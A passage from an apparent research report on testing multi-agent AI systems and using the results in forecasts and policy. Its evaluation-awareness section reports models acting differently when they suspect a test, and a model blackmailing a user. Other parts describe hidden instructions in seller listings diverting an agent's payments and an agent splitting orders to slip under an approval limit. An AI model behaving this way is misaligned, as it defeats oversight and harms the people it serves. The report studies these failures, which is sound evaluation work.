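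A regular schedule also doesn't mean the content is the agent's own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set each MoltBook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent could post spam every four hours because its owner told it to. Counting agent accounts is also misleading because many agents share an owner. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found that MoltBook's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. If an owner gives all 88 the same instructions, they are closer to one independent case than to 88.

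This affects how to read larger studies of the site. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after a post had received many upvotes, and that hostile early comments led to more conflict in later replies. Both patterns would matter for planning, but an owner who watches the votes and prompts the agent to post again would also produce the first one. Studying agents whose owners agree to leave them alone for a month would help separate the agents' own responses to upvotes from their owners' prompting.

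### Possibility, frequency and cause

| Source | Separate histories | Frequencies it supports | A test of causes would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | One | Counts within one log | Fresh copies of the agents with blank memories |
| Emergence World | Several per town, one reported in full | Which outcomes recur with the same models and rules | More runs that change one agent or rule at a time |
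| TerraLingua | Several | Which patterns recur in one simulated world | Restarts with and without a particular note |
| Hugging Face attack | One | Shares of agents within one event | Repeat launches with only solvable tasks |
| MoltBook | One | Counts of accounts, not of independent agents | Reliable records of who prompted each post |

All of these except MoltBook provide good evidence that agents can do certain things without a person prompting each step. Planners can use that evidence to decide what to guard against, but to decide how much to spend, they also need to know how often the behavior happens. Finding out usually requires turning the event into an experiment, as Anthropic did when it staged the dispute between three agents on a shared machine.

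An evaluator could do the same with the Village's contact list by scripting one agent to mention a file that doesn't exist and counting how often the others act on it over 100 runs. The evaluator could then repeat the 100 runs with a rule that agents must open a file before relying on it. Comparing the two rates would show whether the rule works, which we can't learn from the original log.

The result would still be a failure rate per staged occasion. To forecast how often such failures will happen in the world, a planner also needs to know how often the occasion arises. For events like the Hugging Face attack, the planner needs to know how many comparable launches ended without an attack. AI companies could publish that number, because they keep records of those launches.

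## Do test results hold for deployed systems and for later models?

A planner could learn from launch records how often dangerous situations arise, but agents might behave differently in those situations than they did when an evaluator staged one. External validity is the extent to which a test result holds outside the test. Suppose an evaluator puts six pricing agents in a simulated market for hotel rooms and finds that they collude to keep prices 15% above the competitive level. A tourism ministry that wants to use this figure would need to ask four questions.

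| Question | How the hotel result could fail | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test measure what it names? | The agents misread their costs and never colluded | Give one agent no rivals and see whether it still misreads them |
| Does the result repeat? | The next run gives 2% | Run the market many times from the same start |
| Does it hold in deployment? | Hotel managers override high prices | Compare with prices on a real booking site |
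| Does it survive the next model? | A newer model refuses to collude, or does it better | Repeat the test with each new model |

A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical coordination benchmark that counts messages expressing agreement. Its scores might be highly repeatable, but the AI Village agents would have scored well on it for agreeing that a list of 93 invented contacts was real.

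### Agents as stand-ins for people

Researchers use agent simulations to learn either about people or about the agents themselves. For example, a sociologist might give a thousand agents the biographies of voters and watch them argue about a tax to learn about people, while an evaluator of pricing agents wants to learn how those agents behave.

The best-known criticism concerns simulations of people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) places these simulations in a tradition that began with Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s. The simulated people in those older models followed simple rules, and critics objected that real people are more complicated and that modellers had mostly made the rules up. Other researchers could almost never replicate the models, and some findings turned out to be the result of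 software bugs.

Language models make simulated people more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg think the models also make a simulation harder to check against reality. Nobody can say exactly why a model gives a particular answer, and a model playing a member of a social group often produces a caricature. The journal version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), adds that models tend to be politer and wordier than people and may repeat findings from the social science they were trained on.

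Larooij and Törnberg found that many of the studies they reviewed checked only whether the simulated behaviour seemed believable. They prefer a standard called operational validity, which requires a simulation's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose in the situations it is meant to cover.

When a study is about the agents themselves, they don't need to resemble people, and some faults in simulations of people become findings about the agents. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) mentions a lack of behavioural diversity among the concerns about simulating society with language models. This uniformity makes a simulated electorate a poor model of voters, but a market of similar pricing agents may be a good model of hotels that all use the same software.

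The objection applies again if the test also includes simulated people. If language models play the hotel guests and accept high prices more readily than real guests would, the 15% figure is too high. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that even if a simulation shows a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, other mechanisms may produce the same one. This warning applies to both uses. High prices in the simulated market wouldn't prove that agents caused high prices in an actual city.

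### What a test leaves out

Reid and colleagues advise testing agents exactly as their owner will deploy them, with the same tools and prompt wording. They also suggest repeating the test with prompts that are worded differently but mean the same thing. If the 15% then becomes 3%, the ministry will know that the result depends heavily on the evaluator's wording, which makes it weaker evidence about hotels.

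Simplifying a test can hide problems too. An agent that does well with three tools may choose badly among fifty. A short run may end before the agents have adapted to each other. More detail helps only up to a point, because a simulation can closely resemble hotels in general and still be hard to match to the hotels of one city.

Most simulations also have nothing real at stake. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was an exception. Its agents bargained for volunteers, who then exchanged the actual goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes four parallel versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and two also included the smaller Haiku 4.5. People represented by Opus got better outcomes than those represented by Haiku.

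This is better evidence about deployed agents than an invented market, because real owners had told the agents what they wanted. But at $22 a deal, nobody has much reason to spend weeks tuning an agent to exploit the others, whereas a hotel chain would have a very good reason to do so.

### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain* gives an early example from 2024. While reading essays by the investor Paul Graham, Claude 3 Opus found a sentence about the best pizza toppings and remarked that someone might have inserted it to see if the model was paying attention. Later models noticed more serious tests. When researchers asked OpenAI's o3 to make a password program run impossibly fast, it reasoned that the request was probably a trap.

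According to Nadeau, models that are asked directly whether a scenario is real or fake answer correctly about 75% of the time. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 415* on a study in which nine models did far better than chance at recognising tests, but worse than people. Those models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at this.

It is less clear how this recognition affects what models do. Nadeau describes how QwQ-32B suspected a test and refused to help with racist intimidation. Claude Opus 4 noticed that a scenario was artificial but blackmailed the user anyway. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a more informative experiment. Covert behaviour increased when researchers deleted a model's reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning from other transcripts. So these models did act on their suspicions to some extent.

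Suppose an agent hides information in 10% of the runs it believes are real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 5.2% (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%), about half the rate in deployment. The evaluator could reduce this error by excluding runs in which the agent mentions a test, but an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Agents can also mistake real work for a test. Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that Gemini 3 Pro suspected it was in a test and believed it was living in a "simulated 2025", although the AI Village gives agents access to the real internet. An agent that thinks a real customer is simulated might see no harm in cheating them, so evaluators should also measure how often agents make this mistake.

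Kozobarich and Horwitz saw other false beliefs spread from the Gemini agents to the rest of the Village. Claude agents came to believe that the platform was fundamentally broken, and some stopped attempting tasks they could have done. The belief in a simulation could plausibly spread the same way, though Kozobarich and Horwitz don't report that it did. They call their account far from rigorous. They also suspect that a smaller model rewrites Gemini's reasoning before viewers see it, and they aren't sure which model the confusion comes from.

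Nadeau proposes giving new models the real inputs that led older models to misbehave, since real inputs contain nothing fake for a model to notice. This is harder with groups, because the other agents' recorded replies stop making sense as soon as one agent does something different. An evaluator could replay a real log up to the critical moment and let new agents continue from there.

### Why results age

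Results about groups can change when a new model is released. In Anthropic's trials, newer models settled disputes that older ones fought to the end. Retraining can also change how a model behaves. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, report that retraining changed a leading model's measured preferences in economic games, and that the model then behaved more safely in unrelated situations. A developer could therefore unintentionally change how pricing agents treat each other.

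Training agents to work together could change their behaviour more than an ordinary upgrade does. In August 2025, Epoch AI noted that the prompts in Anthropic's research system specified each helper's role and how many helpers the lead agent should start. Epoch expected such prompts to disappear as models learned to make these choices themselves, just as "let's think step by step" became unnecessary once developers trained models to reason. It also thought a major laboratory might well announce, within a year or two, a model explicitly trained to coordinate.

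The evidence since then is mixed. In April 2026, Yan still blamed agents' poor communication on training that had never required it. In August 2026, Anthropic's bug-hunting agents specialised without assigned roles, as Epoch AI would have predicted, but this doesn't show that group training was the reason.

Researchers have also found ways to replace fixed roles without training the model. Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes societies of 10 to 17 agents that run on existing language models. Agents earn money and get more chances to act when they help complete a task. Those that don't help lose money and may be removed. Agents learn to specialise in response to prices. Because the group's members and their roles can change, a test on its first day may be a poor guide to how it behaves a month later.

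Agents trained together may behave differently from agents that are only prompted to cooperate. Training rewards whatever helps the group succeed, and if an agent's partners are always honest, that could easily include believing them without checking. This habit would save time within a team but be dangerous in an open market. Kozobarich notes that the group features AI companies are adding, such as specialist helpers and separate models that grade work, depend partly on all the agents coming from one model family. A model that cooperates well with its own copies might do badly with a competitor's agents, so evaluators need to test it with both.

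### Findings that should last longer

A finding should hold for about as long as its cause persists. Failures caused by a model's limited ability will probably disappear first. Kozobarich expects better models to fix the most basic mistakes in the Village, but not the agents' habit of keeping exhaustive records that none of them read.

Conflicts that come from incentives should persist even as models improve. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with two agents. One must keep products in stock, and the other must minimise the money tied up in unsold goods. The second agent starts delaying orders and then requires approval for any above $10,000. The first responds by splitting large orders into purchases of $9,999. A better model wouldn't remove this conflict and might find cleverer ways round the limit. The retailer would have to change the agents' targets.

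The ministry can likewise keep assuming that hotels gain from colluding. But models can behave very differently under the same incentives, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemmas, so for each new model the ministry needs to remeasure how often the hotels' agents collude.

Errors should also stay correlated among copies of later models. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but its copies will still tend to make the same ones.

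| Finding | What it depends on | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail to share facts that only one of them knows | The model's skill | With every new model |
| Sellers with a private channel fix prices | The gain from collusion and the model's willingness | When the model or the market's rules change |
| Summaries keep conclusions and drop doubts | The memory system | When the owner changes how memory works |
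| Copies make the same mistakes | Many owners using one model | When owners switch to different models |

### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues wrote their report for the Gradient Institute, with support from the Australian government. They argue that no single test can establish how a group will behave, and that an organisation should gather evidence in four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences than the last. The benefits office from earlier, with one agent drafting decisions and another checking them, could do it like this:

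1. **Simulation.** The agents handle invented claims, some containing deliberate traps.
2. **Sandbox.** They use the office's actual software on copies of old files, and no letters go out.
3. **Pilot.** They handle 300 real claims, and staff review every decision.
4. **Full deployment.** Staff monitor known problems and look for new ones.

If the checker catches 95% of errors in the sandbox but only 80% in the pilot, the office should find out why before going further. The pilot may also make the agents look better than they are. Reid and colleagues warn that close human oversight can hide coordination problems that appear only when people supervise less closely.

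They also recommend combining different kinds of evidence at each stage, such as logs of the agents' actions, comparisons with a suitable baseline, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. If a language model grades the logs, someone should first check its grades against human grades on a sample. Agreement between methods is most convincing when the methods have different weaknesses, because two simulations that use the same unrealistic claims could agree and both be wrong.

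Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate found in simulation by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. If the checker misses 2% of errors in simulation and the office chooses a factor of 3, it should plan for 6%. They advise a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex setting.

The factor is a guess until somebody has compared similar tests with similar deployments. It also doesn't help when a simulation finds no problems, because three times zero is zero. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so the office should multiply 1% rather than zero. To find rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend stress tests rather than many ordinary runs.

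Their report covers only systems that one organisation controls. No one controls every hotel's agent, so no one can run a pilot for the whole market. A booking site could run something close to one by admitting agents in one city before the others.

### An economy test with its predictions fixed in advance

Researchers who choose their predictions after seeing the results can nearly always find one that fits. Pre-registration prevents this by fixing the predictions, and what counts as success, before the experiment. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) pre-registered an experiment on small economies of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, which cost $138.76 in total. A public funding proposal, Manifund's *Stage 2 pre-registered multi-agent value dynamics test*, contains the same two main predictions.

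The first prediction is that what an agent knows determines how fast it gains on the others. Three coin tosses give eight possible results. Each agent learns something about the tosses, states how likely it thinks each result is, and bets its money in those proportions. The agents that bet on the correct result share the pool. If bₐ is the fraction of agent a's money on the correct result and B is the average fraction across all agents, its wealth grows by ln(bₐ/B) in that round. B is the same for everyone, so it cancels when one agent's growth is subtracted from another's. On average, this gives

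Gₐ − G_b = Iₐ − I_b,

where G is an agent's growth and I is how much information its stated probabilities contain. For example, an agent that knows two tosses puts half its money on each of two results, while an agent that knows one toss puts a quarter on each of four. The first always has twice as much on the correct result, so its wealth doubles relative to the second's in every round. The difference in growth is ln 2, or 0.693, which is also the information in one toss.

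The largest deviation was 0.046, within the 0.05 Qian allowed, so the prediction passed. But as Qian points out, the equation holds automatically if the agents state exactly the right probabilities. Qian also questioned the agents separately and calculated their winnings from their answers. This part therefore shows mainly that Opus 4.8 reasons well about coin tosses, and provides little evidence about how agents affect each other.

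The agents bet against each other in a live market of 40 rounds, which Qian ran five times. An agent with perfect information about one toss competed with two that had unreliable information about it, and it ended with at least 99.9% of the money every time. The supporting prediction that two copies with identical information would finish about equally rich failed, holding in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents tended to bet everything, so a copy that happened to bet differently from the other could lose all its money in one round and never recover.

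The second prediction concerns incentives. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. Position 12 gave a reward of 12g, representing the temptation to misbehave, and position 0 gave a bonus γ for doing what the designer wanted. Agents also received a small reward for being near each other. The theory predicts that the group's average distance from position 0 is proportional to Vg/γ, where V measures how spread out the agents are. Doubling the bonus would halve the distance if V stayed the same.

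The agents bunched together in all 72 runs. V never reached the minimum that Qian had set for a fair test, so under the pre-registered rules the formula neither passed nor failed. Qian calls this result "domain not found".

The agents mostly chose the position that paid more. When the bonus was larger than 12g, all 20 chose position 0 in every run. When it was smaller, most groups settled at or near position 12. Comparing the two payments correctly predicts where most runs ended up for all nine combinations Qian tried, which is good evidence that evaluators can predict a group's conduct from simple incentives. The exceptions occurred when the payments were close. With a bonus of 6 against a reward of 8.4, one group out of eight ended up near position 0, and an evaluator who ran the test only once could have seen only that result.

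Qian had earlier tried the same nine combinations with a much smaller model, and its agents stayed scattered as if choosing at random. Tests on groups of cheap models may therefore be a poor guide to how groups of better models behave.

Qian concludes that interventions on such populations either switch the whole group or do nothing. That goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from one author, one leading model and groups of at most 20 agents. The experiment also rewarded agents for standing together, which encouraged bunching, and every agent faced the same payments. Agents working for hotels with different costs and customers would have more reason to spread out.

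### Publishing predictions before a deployment

Qian predicted the results of laboratory runs, but measuring external validity requires predicting the results of a deployment. Suppose a booking site plans to admit pricing agents in 20 cities over a year. Before agents enter each city, one team runs group experiments with the models, prompts and rules the site will use, then publishes a range that it thinks has an 80% chance of containing the change in average prices. A second team predicts the change from tests of single agents, and a third predicts it from the results in cities that already have agents. Three months after agents enter the city, the site releases its records and an outsider scores the predictions.

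About 16 of the 20 ranges should contain the actual change. A team could achieve this with ranges too wide to be useful, so the score should also penalise width. For an 80% range, statisticians use

score = width + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range,

and lower scores are better. If prices rise by 17%, a range of 5% to 15% scores 10 + 10 × 2 = 30. A range of −10% to 30% scores 40, even though it contains the right answer.

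The same trial can show whether results still hold for the next model. When the site announces an upgrade, each team publishes a new prediction before anyone tests the new model.

Publishing a prediction may affect the outcome, since a site that reads a warning about collusion will probably change its rules. The teams could give their predictions of harmless quantities to a third party, who would release them after the three months. A team that predicts serious harm has to warn the site, but it can also predict what will happen if the site takes its advice.

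If the group experiments score best, the ministry has good reason to use them for similar markets. If they consistently predict price rises twice as large as the real ones across cities, the ministry can halve future predictions, using a safety factor based on measured errors rather than a guess. If their errors follow no pattern, the experiments show only what pricing agents can do, and the ministry should base its forecasts on the cities that have already opened.

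## How measurements of agent groups enter forecasts and plans

The tourism ministry's question is unusually easy to test because it concerns hotel prices, which a simulated market produces. Most planners ask about things that are harder to measure. A government that wants to know how fast AI research will move, for example, can't run next year's research as a test, so it has to forecast in several steps. The planner first names the social quantity and picks a measurable proxy for it. Evaluators then measure the proxy with several models and group sizes, and a forecaster puts the results, with their uncertainty, into a model of the wider system. The planner also has to say which decision the forecast could change.

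| Step | Pace of AI research | Shopping by agents | Selling in a market panic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social quantity | Progress per year | What customers gain from their purchases | How far prices fall |
| Stand-in | Confirmed results on research tasks | Consumer welfare in a simulated market | Net sales by simulated funds after a shock |
| What evaluators vary | Model and group size | Model and number of sellers | Model and share of funds using it |
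| What the forecaster adds | Supply of computing, time for human approval | How many customers use agents | What real funds own |
| Decision | How quickly a regulator must be able to act | Whether a site should delay offers | When to halt trading |

A poor proxy measure makes every forecast and plan based on it less reliable. For example, if evaluators count research papers instead of confirmed results, a group of agents can score well just by writing more papers.

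A forecast is of little use to someone who can't act on it, so it helps to settle first which decision it should inform. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide deployments into three stages by who can act: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. At each stage, more of the useful controls are beyond any one organisation's reach. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most groups today are teams run by a single actor. Those teams' owners can act on a forecast themselves, but acting on a forecast about a whole market takes a marketplace, regulator or standards body.

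### What 1,000 times as many agents would do for research

Suppose a laboratory goes from 30 research agents to 30,000, about as many as Anthropic had running at once in August 2026. If research output grows as N^k, where N is the number of agents, the increase in output depends heavily on k. The values below are illustrative, not estimates.

| k | Output with 1,000 times as many agents | Time to do what used to take a year |
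|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 times | 23 days |
| 0.55 | 45 times | 8 days |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 3 days |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 9 hours |

The exponent comes from growth economics. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the stock of ideas A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and it plays the role of k here. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones.

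Economic history doesn't determine λ on its own. If the number of researchers grows steadily at a rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn/(1 − φ), so long-run growth rates determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ). For example, ideas grow half as fast as the number of researchers both when λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.2 and when λ = 0.7 and φ = −0.4. But if a laboratory adds 1,000 times as many agents, the immediate speed-up is about eight times as large with the second pair of values as with the first. In both cases, the speed-up then shrinks as ideas accumulate.

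Group experiments can change the number of researchers directly. An evaluator would run groups of several sizes for the same number of hours, with the same budget for each agent. Total computation therefore rises with group size, unlike in a matched-budget comparison. If N₁ agents produce Y₁ and N₂ agents produce Y₂, then

k = ln(Y₂/Y₁) / ln(N₂/N₁).

k is 0.4 if groups of 80 produce 2.3 times as much as groups of 10, and 0.7 if they produce 4.3 times as much. An evaluator who tests more than two group sizes can also check whether k stays the same as groups grow.

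Small errors in k become large errors in the forecast. If output typically varies by 30% between runs and an evaluator gets k = 0.55 from ten runs at each of those two sizes, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.42 to 0.68. The forecast for 1,000 times as many agents then ranges from 19 to 107 times the output, even if k stays constant far beyond 80 agents. Using the average exponent also underestimates expected output. If exponents of 0.4 and 0.7 are equally likely, the expected output is 71 times the original, but their average, 0.55, gives only 45 times.

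Evaluators can study duplication by starting one agent many times and counting how many different ideas it tries first across the runs. If the chance of picking an idea falls with the square of its popularity rank, so that the second most popular is a quarter as likely as the first, the number of different ideas grows roughly as the square root of the number of runs. Agents that can talk to each other may cover more ideas by dividing them up, though Anthropic's agents often chose the same kinds of program anyway.

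Anthropic's game-building trial had a suitable range of group sizes, from 10 to 80 agents. If each agent had proposed as many changes in a group of 80 as in a group of 10, but the share that agents merged had halved, the number of merged changes would have risen fourfold, giving a k of about 0.67. But all the games were bad, so merged changes were a poor measure of progress.

The flaw search doesn't show how k depends on the number of agents working at once, because the experiment had only one size of cooperating group. Its 45 cooperating agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate as they worked longer, but this gives k = 1 only if adding agents has the same effect as adding time. With 1,000 times as many agents, each of the 15 projects would have 3,000, and they would presumably start finding the same flaws. Research also depends more on earlier results than a flaw search does,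 and many experiments need scarce computing power.

The exponent may matter less than what the agents have to wait for. If training runs and human approval take up 10% of the laboratory's time and can't go any faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/S),

where S is the speed-up of everything else. A 16-fold speed-up of the agents' work then gives 6.4 overall, and a 126-fold speed-up gives 9.3. The eightfold disagreement shrinks to less than 50%, and no number of agents can get the laboratory past 10. A forecaster who can afford only one study might learn more by timing the approvals than by measuring k.

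### Consumer welfare when agents buy and sell

Some experiments measure a social quantity directly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. In one version, customers want dishes from Mexican restaurants that also offer amenities such as parking or live music. Each customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks questions, receives offers and pays. A second version has building contractors instead of restaurants.

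Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' gains and losses. Each customer gains V·F − P, where V is the value of a satisfactory meal, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. V is set at twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $20 on average and the agent buys them for $18 while meeting every requirement, the customer gains $22. If the agent pays $18 at a restaurant without the required parking, the customer loses $18.

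Comparing versions of the market showed that the search tool needed fixing. When it returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, the leading models did worse, though they still beat an imaginary shopper who always bought the cheapest matching meal without checking for parking or music. A marketplace operator might therefore help customers more by improving search than by waiting for better agents.

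When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of a better result. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so a forecaster who assumed that agents would compare every seller would have been badly wrong.

The agents also strongly favoured whichever business made the first offer, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage over later ones at 10 to 30 times. The bias was mildest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

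To forecast how much customers will overpay because agents accept the first offer, a planner needs to know how often agents do this, how much offers differ and how many purchases agents make. Suppose three suitable restaurants charge $8, $10 and $12, and their offers arrive in random order. An agent that always takes the first offer pays $10 on average, while one that compares all three pays $8. If agents take the first offer 90% of the time and compare all three the rest of the time, they pay $9.80 on average. Over a million purchases, customers would pay $1.8 million more than if agents always compared. The cost could be higher still, because a restaurant that knows it will answer first has less reason to keep its price down.

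The simulation leaves that response out. Its agents don't learn from past purchases, its customers and businesses are invented, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. The percentages also depend on how the researchers defined welfare. Overpaying by $2 for a $20 meal costs a customer 10% of the gain if the meal is worth $40, but only 5% if it is worth $60. Planners should therefore use the observed behaviour, such as how often agents accept first offers, and recalculate the gains with real prices.

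They would also need to know which models people use. Some businesses in the simulation advertised fake awards or hid instructions for the buyer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. Two cities with the same share of customers using agents could therefore have very different losses if those customers use different models.

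### Correlated selling in financial markets

Central banks are preparing a similar experiment for finance. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank. The project will have language-model agents manage investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The banks worry that many financial firms relying on the same few models would make the same trades.

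The project's aims, according to a BIS poster, include finding the causes of such correlated behaviour, studying how it amplifies losses under stress, and studying how to change it. In late August 2026, the BIS still listed the project as ongoing and had given no results. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, had already built a stock market with language-model traders who submit orders and explain them in ordinary language. The traders kept to the strategies he assigned them. That makes controlled experiments easier, but if agents follow instructions so reliably, the results will depend heavily on the strategies researchers choose.

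Correlation matters most when one fund's sales cause another fund to sell. Suppose bad news lowers prices by s percent, and every 1% fall triggers sales that lower them by a further m percent. The total fall is

s + sm + sm² + … = s/(1 − m),

as long as m is below 1. If funds disagree about what a price fall means, some buy while others sell, and m stays low. With m = 0.2, a 4% shock becomes a 5% fall. If most funds use the same model and m rises to 0.6, the same shock becomes a 10% fall. A rule that halts trading after a 7% fall would stop the second but have no effect on the first. These numbers are also only illustrative.

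An evaluator could estimate m by giving the simulated funds a series of price falls and recording their net sales. Testing single agents could provide a first estimate, since an evaluator can show one agent the same price fall many times. But the evaluator needs a group test to see whether the agents change their minds as others sell. Although Anthropic's agents could talk to each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they all defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

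Even an accurate m would describe only simulated funds, and the comparison with rule-based managers doesn't show how human managers would have behaved. Central banks could calibrate the simulation by replaying past crashes with rule-based managers and checking that prices fall about as much as they actually did. Replacing those managers with agents would then be a more credible test.

### Putting agents inside an institution

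Evaluators can also test whether an institution keeps working when agents use it or fill its roles. They keep the rules fixed and instruct some agents to undermine the institution while seeming reasonable. If the rules are good, the institution should do its job whichever model fills each role.

For example, a town council asks residents to comment on three possible bus routes and expects most comments to come from residents' agents. The evaluator invents the residents and their travel needs, so the evaluator knows which route is best. Some agents secretly work for a shopping centre that prefers another route, and they submit false comments. Another agent summarises all the comments for the council.

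The evaluator has to decide what counts as passing before running the test. A reasonable standard might be that the council picks the best route in at least 95% of runs without saboteurs and at least 90% when saboteurs make up a fifth of the agents. It should also reject no more than 2% of honest comments, since otherwise the council could pass by ignoring almost everyone. To show with 95% confidence that the council chooses wrongly less than 5% of the time, the evaluator needs 59 runs with no wrong choices, or more runs if any choice is wrong.

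The council may pass the test only because the saboteurs are ineffective. Developers train models to be helpful, so an agent playing a saboteur may drift back to cooperating. The evaluator should first try the saboteurs on a version of the council with an obvious weakness, such as counting every comment without checking who sent it. If they can't exploit that weakness, their failure against the real rules is no evidence that the rules are safe. The evaluator should then repeat the test with saboteurs built on other models, and with people helping the saboteurs plan.

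Prize money could attract better attackers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is spending nearly £50 million on *Scaling Trust*, a programme to help agents coordinate securely. It includes an Arena where agents will run organisations in a small physical economy, operate machines and sell real products. Teams will compete for several million pounds in prizes. In its *Request for Proposal* (2026), ARIA invites anyone in the world to take part and says that the Arena should measure how multi-agent security fails. ARIA now expects the Arena to open in early 2027, instead of the third quarter of 2026 as first planned. Rules that survive attacks there will have passed a much harder test than the bus-route simulation, though competitors may take risks that ordinary firms wouldn't.

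### The 2026 governance memo

The most direct attempt to turn measurements of agent groups into policy is a memo called *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. It came out of a workshop that the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held in Paris in 2026. According to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*, 40 experts took part. The foundation announced the memo on 2 September in *New Memo*, which lists five areas for action:

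| Area | Proposed action | How it could help a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard IDs for agents and registries of models | Shows how many agents use the same model |
| Evaluate | Tests and sandboxes for conflict, collusion and hostile influence | Measures conduct under known rules |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Shows whether conduct changes after deployment |
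| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | Counts failures outside the laboratory |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and purchasing standards | Puts a price on harm |

The last column is an interpretation, not part of the memo. It shows that group tests are only one of the inputs a forecast needs. For example, a sandbox test can show how often agents collude in that setting, but a registry would help forecasters estimate how many markets contain such agents.

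The foundation also names shared terminology as a basic challenge. Without it, evaluators can't combine their results. One might count collusion only when sellers agree in writing, while another counts any identical prices. They could study the same market and report collusion rates of 0% and 80%. Thresholds specify in advance which results will trigger an action. A marketplace might have to investigate whenever agents keep prices 10% above those in comparable cities for a month. If it chose the threshold after seeing the prices, it could always set one high enough to avoid investigating.

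One British programme announced since then covers parts of the memo's "monitor" and "report" areas. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government would also look at how to identify and report near misses, but had not yet worked out the details of any new measures. The announcement came nearly six weeks after the memo, but this is not evidence that the memo prompted it.

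Other public work began earlier. In March, ARIA was looking for a partner to build its Arena. The Australian government funded Reid and colleagues' August report, which identifies who could control each risk but makes no policy recommendations. In June, Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others offered researchers up to $10 million (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). These programmes will probably produce more measurements, but none obliges a government to act on the results.

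### When a measurement would not change the plan

Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation* argues that any system of accountability, liability or oversight depends on a reliable way to understand AI systems. Reliable measurements are still scarce, and Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing evaluation practices don't suit agents. However, some decisions don't have to wait for better evaluation practices.

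Suppose a serious failure among trading agents would cost $500 million, and each of three precautions would cut that loss by 20%, or $100 million. A precaution that costs C million dollars a year is worth buying if the yearly chance of failure is above C/100. Existing evidence puts that chance between 5% and 40%.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Worth buying if the chance of failure is above | Would a better estimate help? |
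|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs that identify agents | $2 million | 2% | No, buy it |
| Delay every trade slightly | $20 million | 20% | Yes |
| Require human approval of every trade | $60 million | 60% | No, don't buy it |

Only the decision to buy the trading delay depends on where in the range the true figure lies. If 10% and 30% are equally likely, buying the delay and going without it have the same expected value. With a perfect test, the regulator would buy it only in the 30% case, where it saves $10 million more than it costs. The test is therefore worth $5 million on average, and an imperfect one is worth less. Many of the experiments described so far cost far less than that, but they are worth paying for only if the regulator would act on the results.

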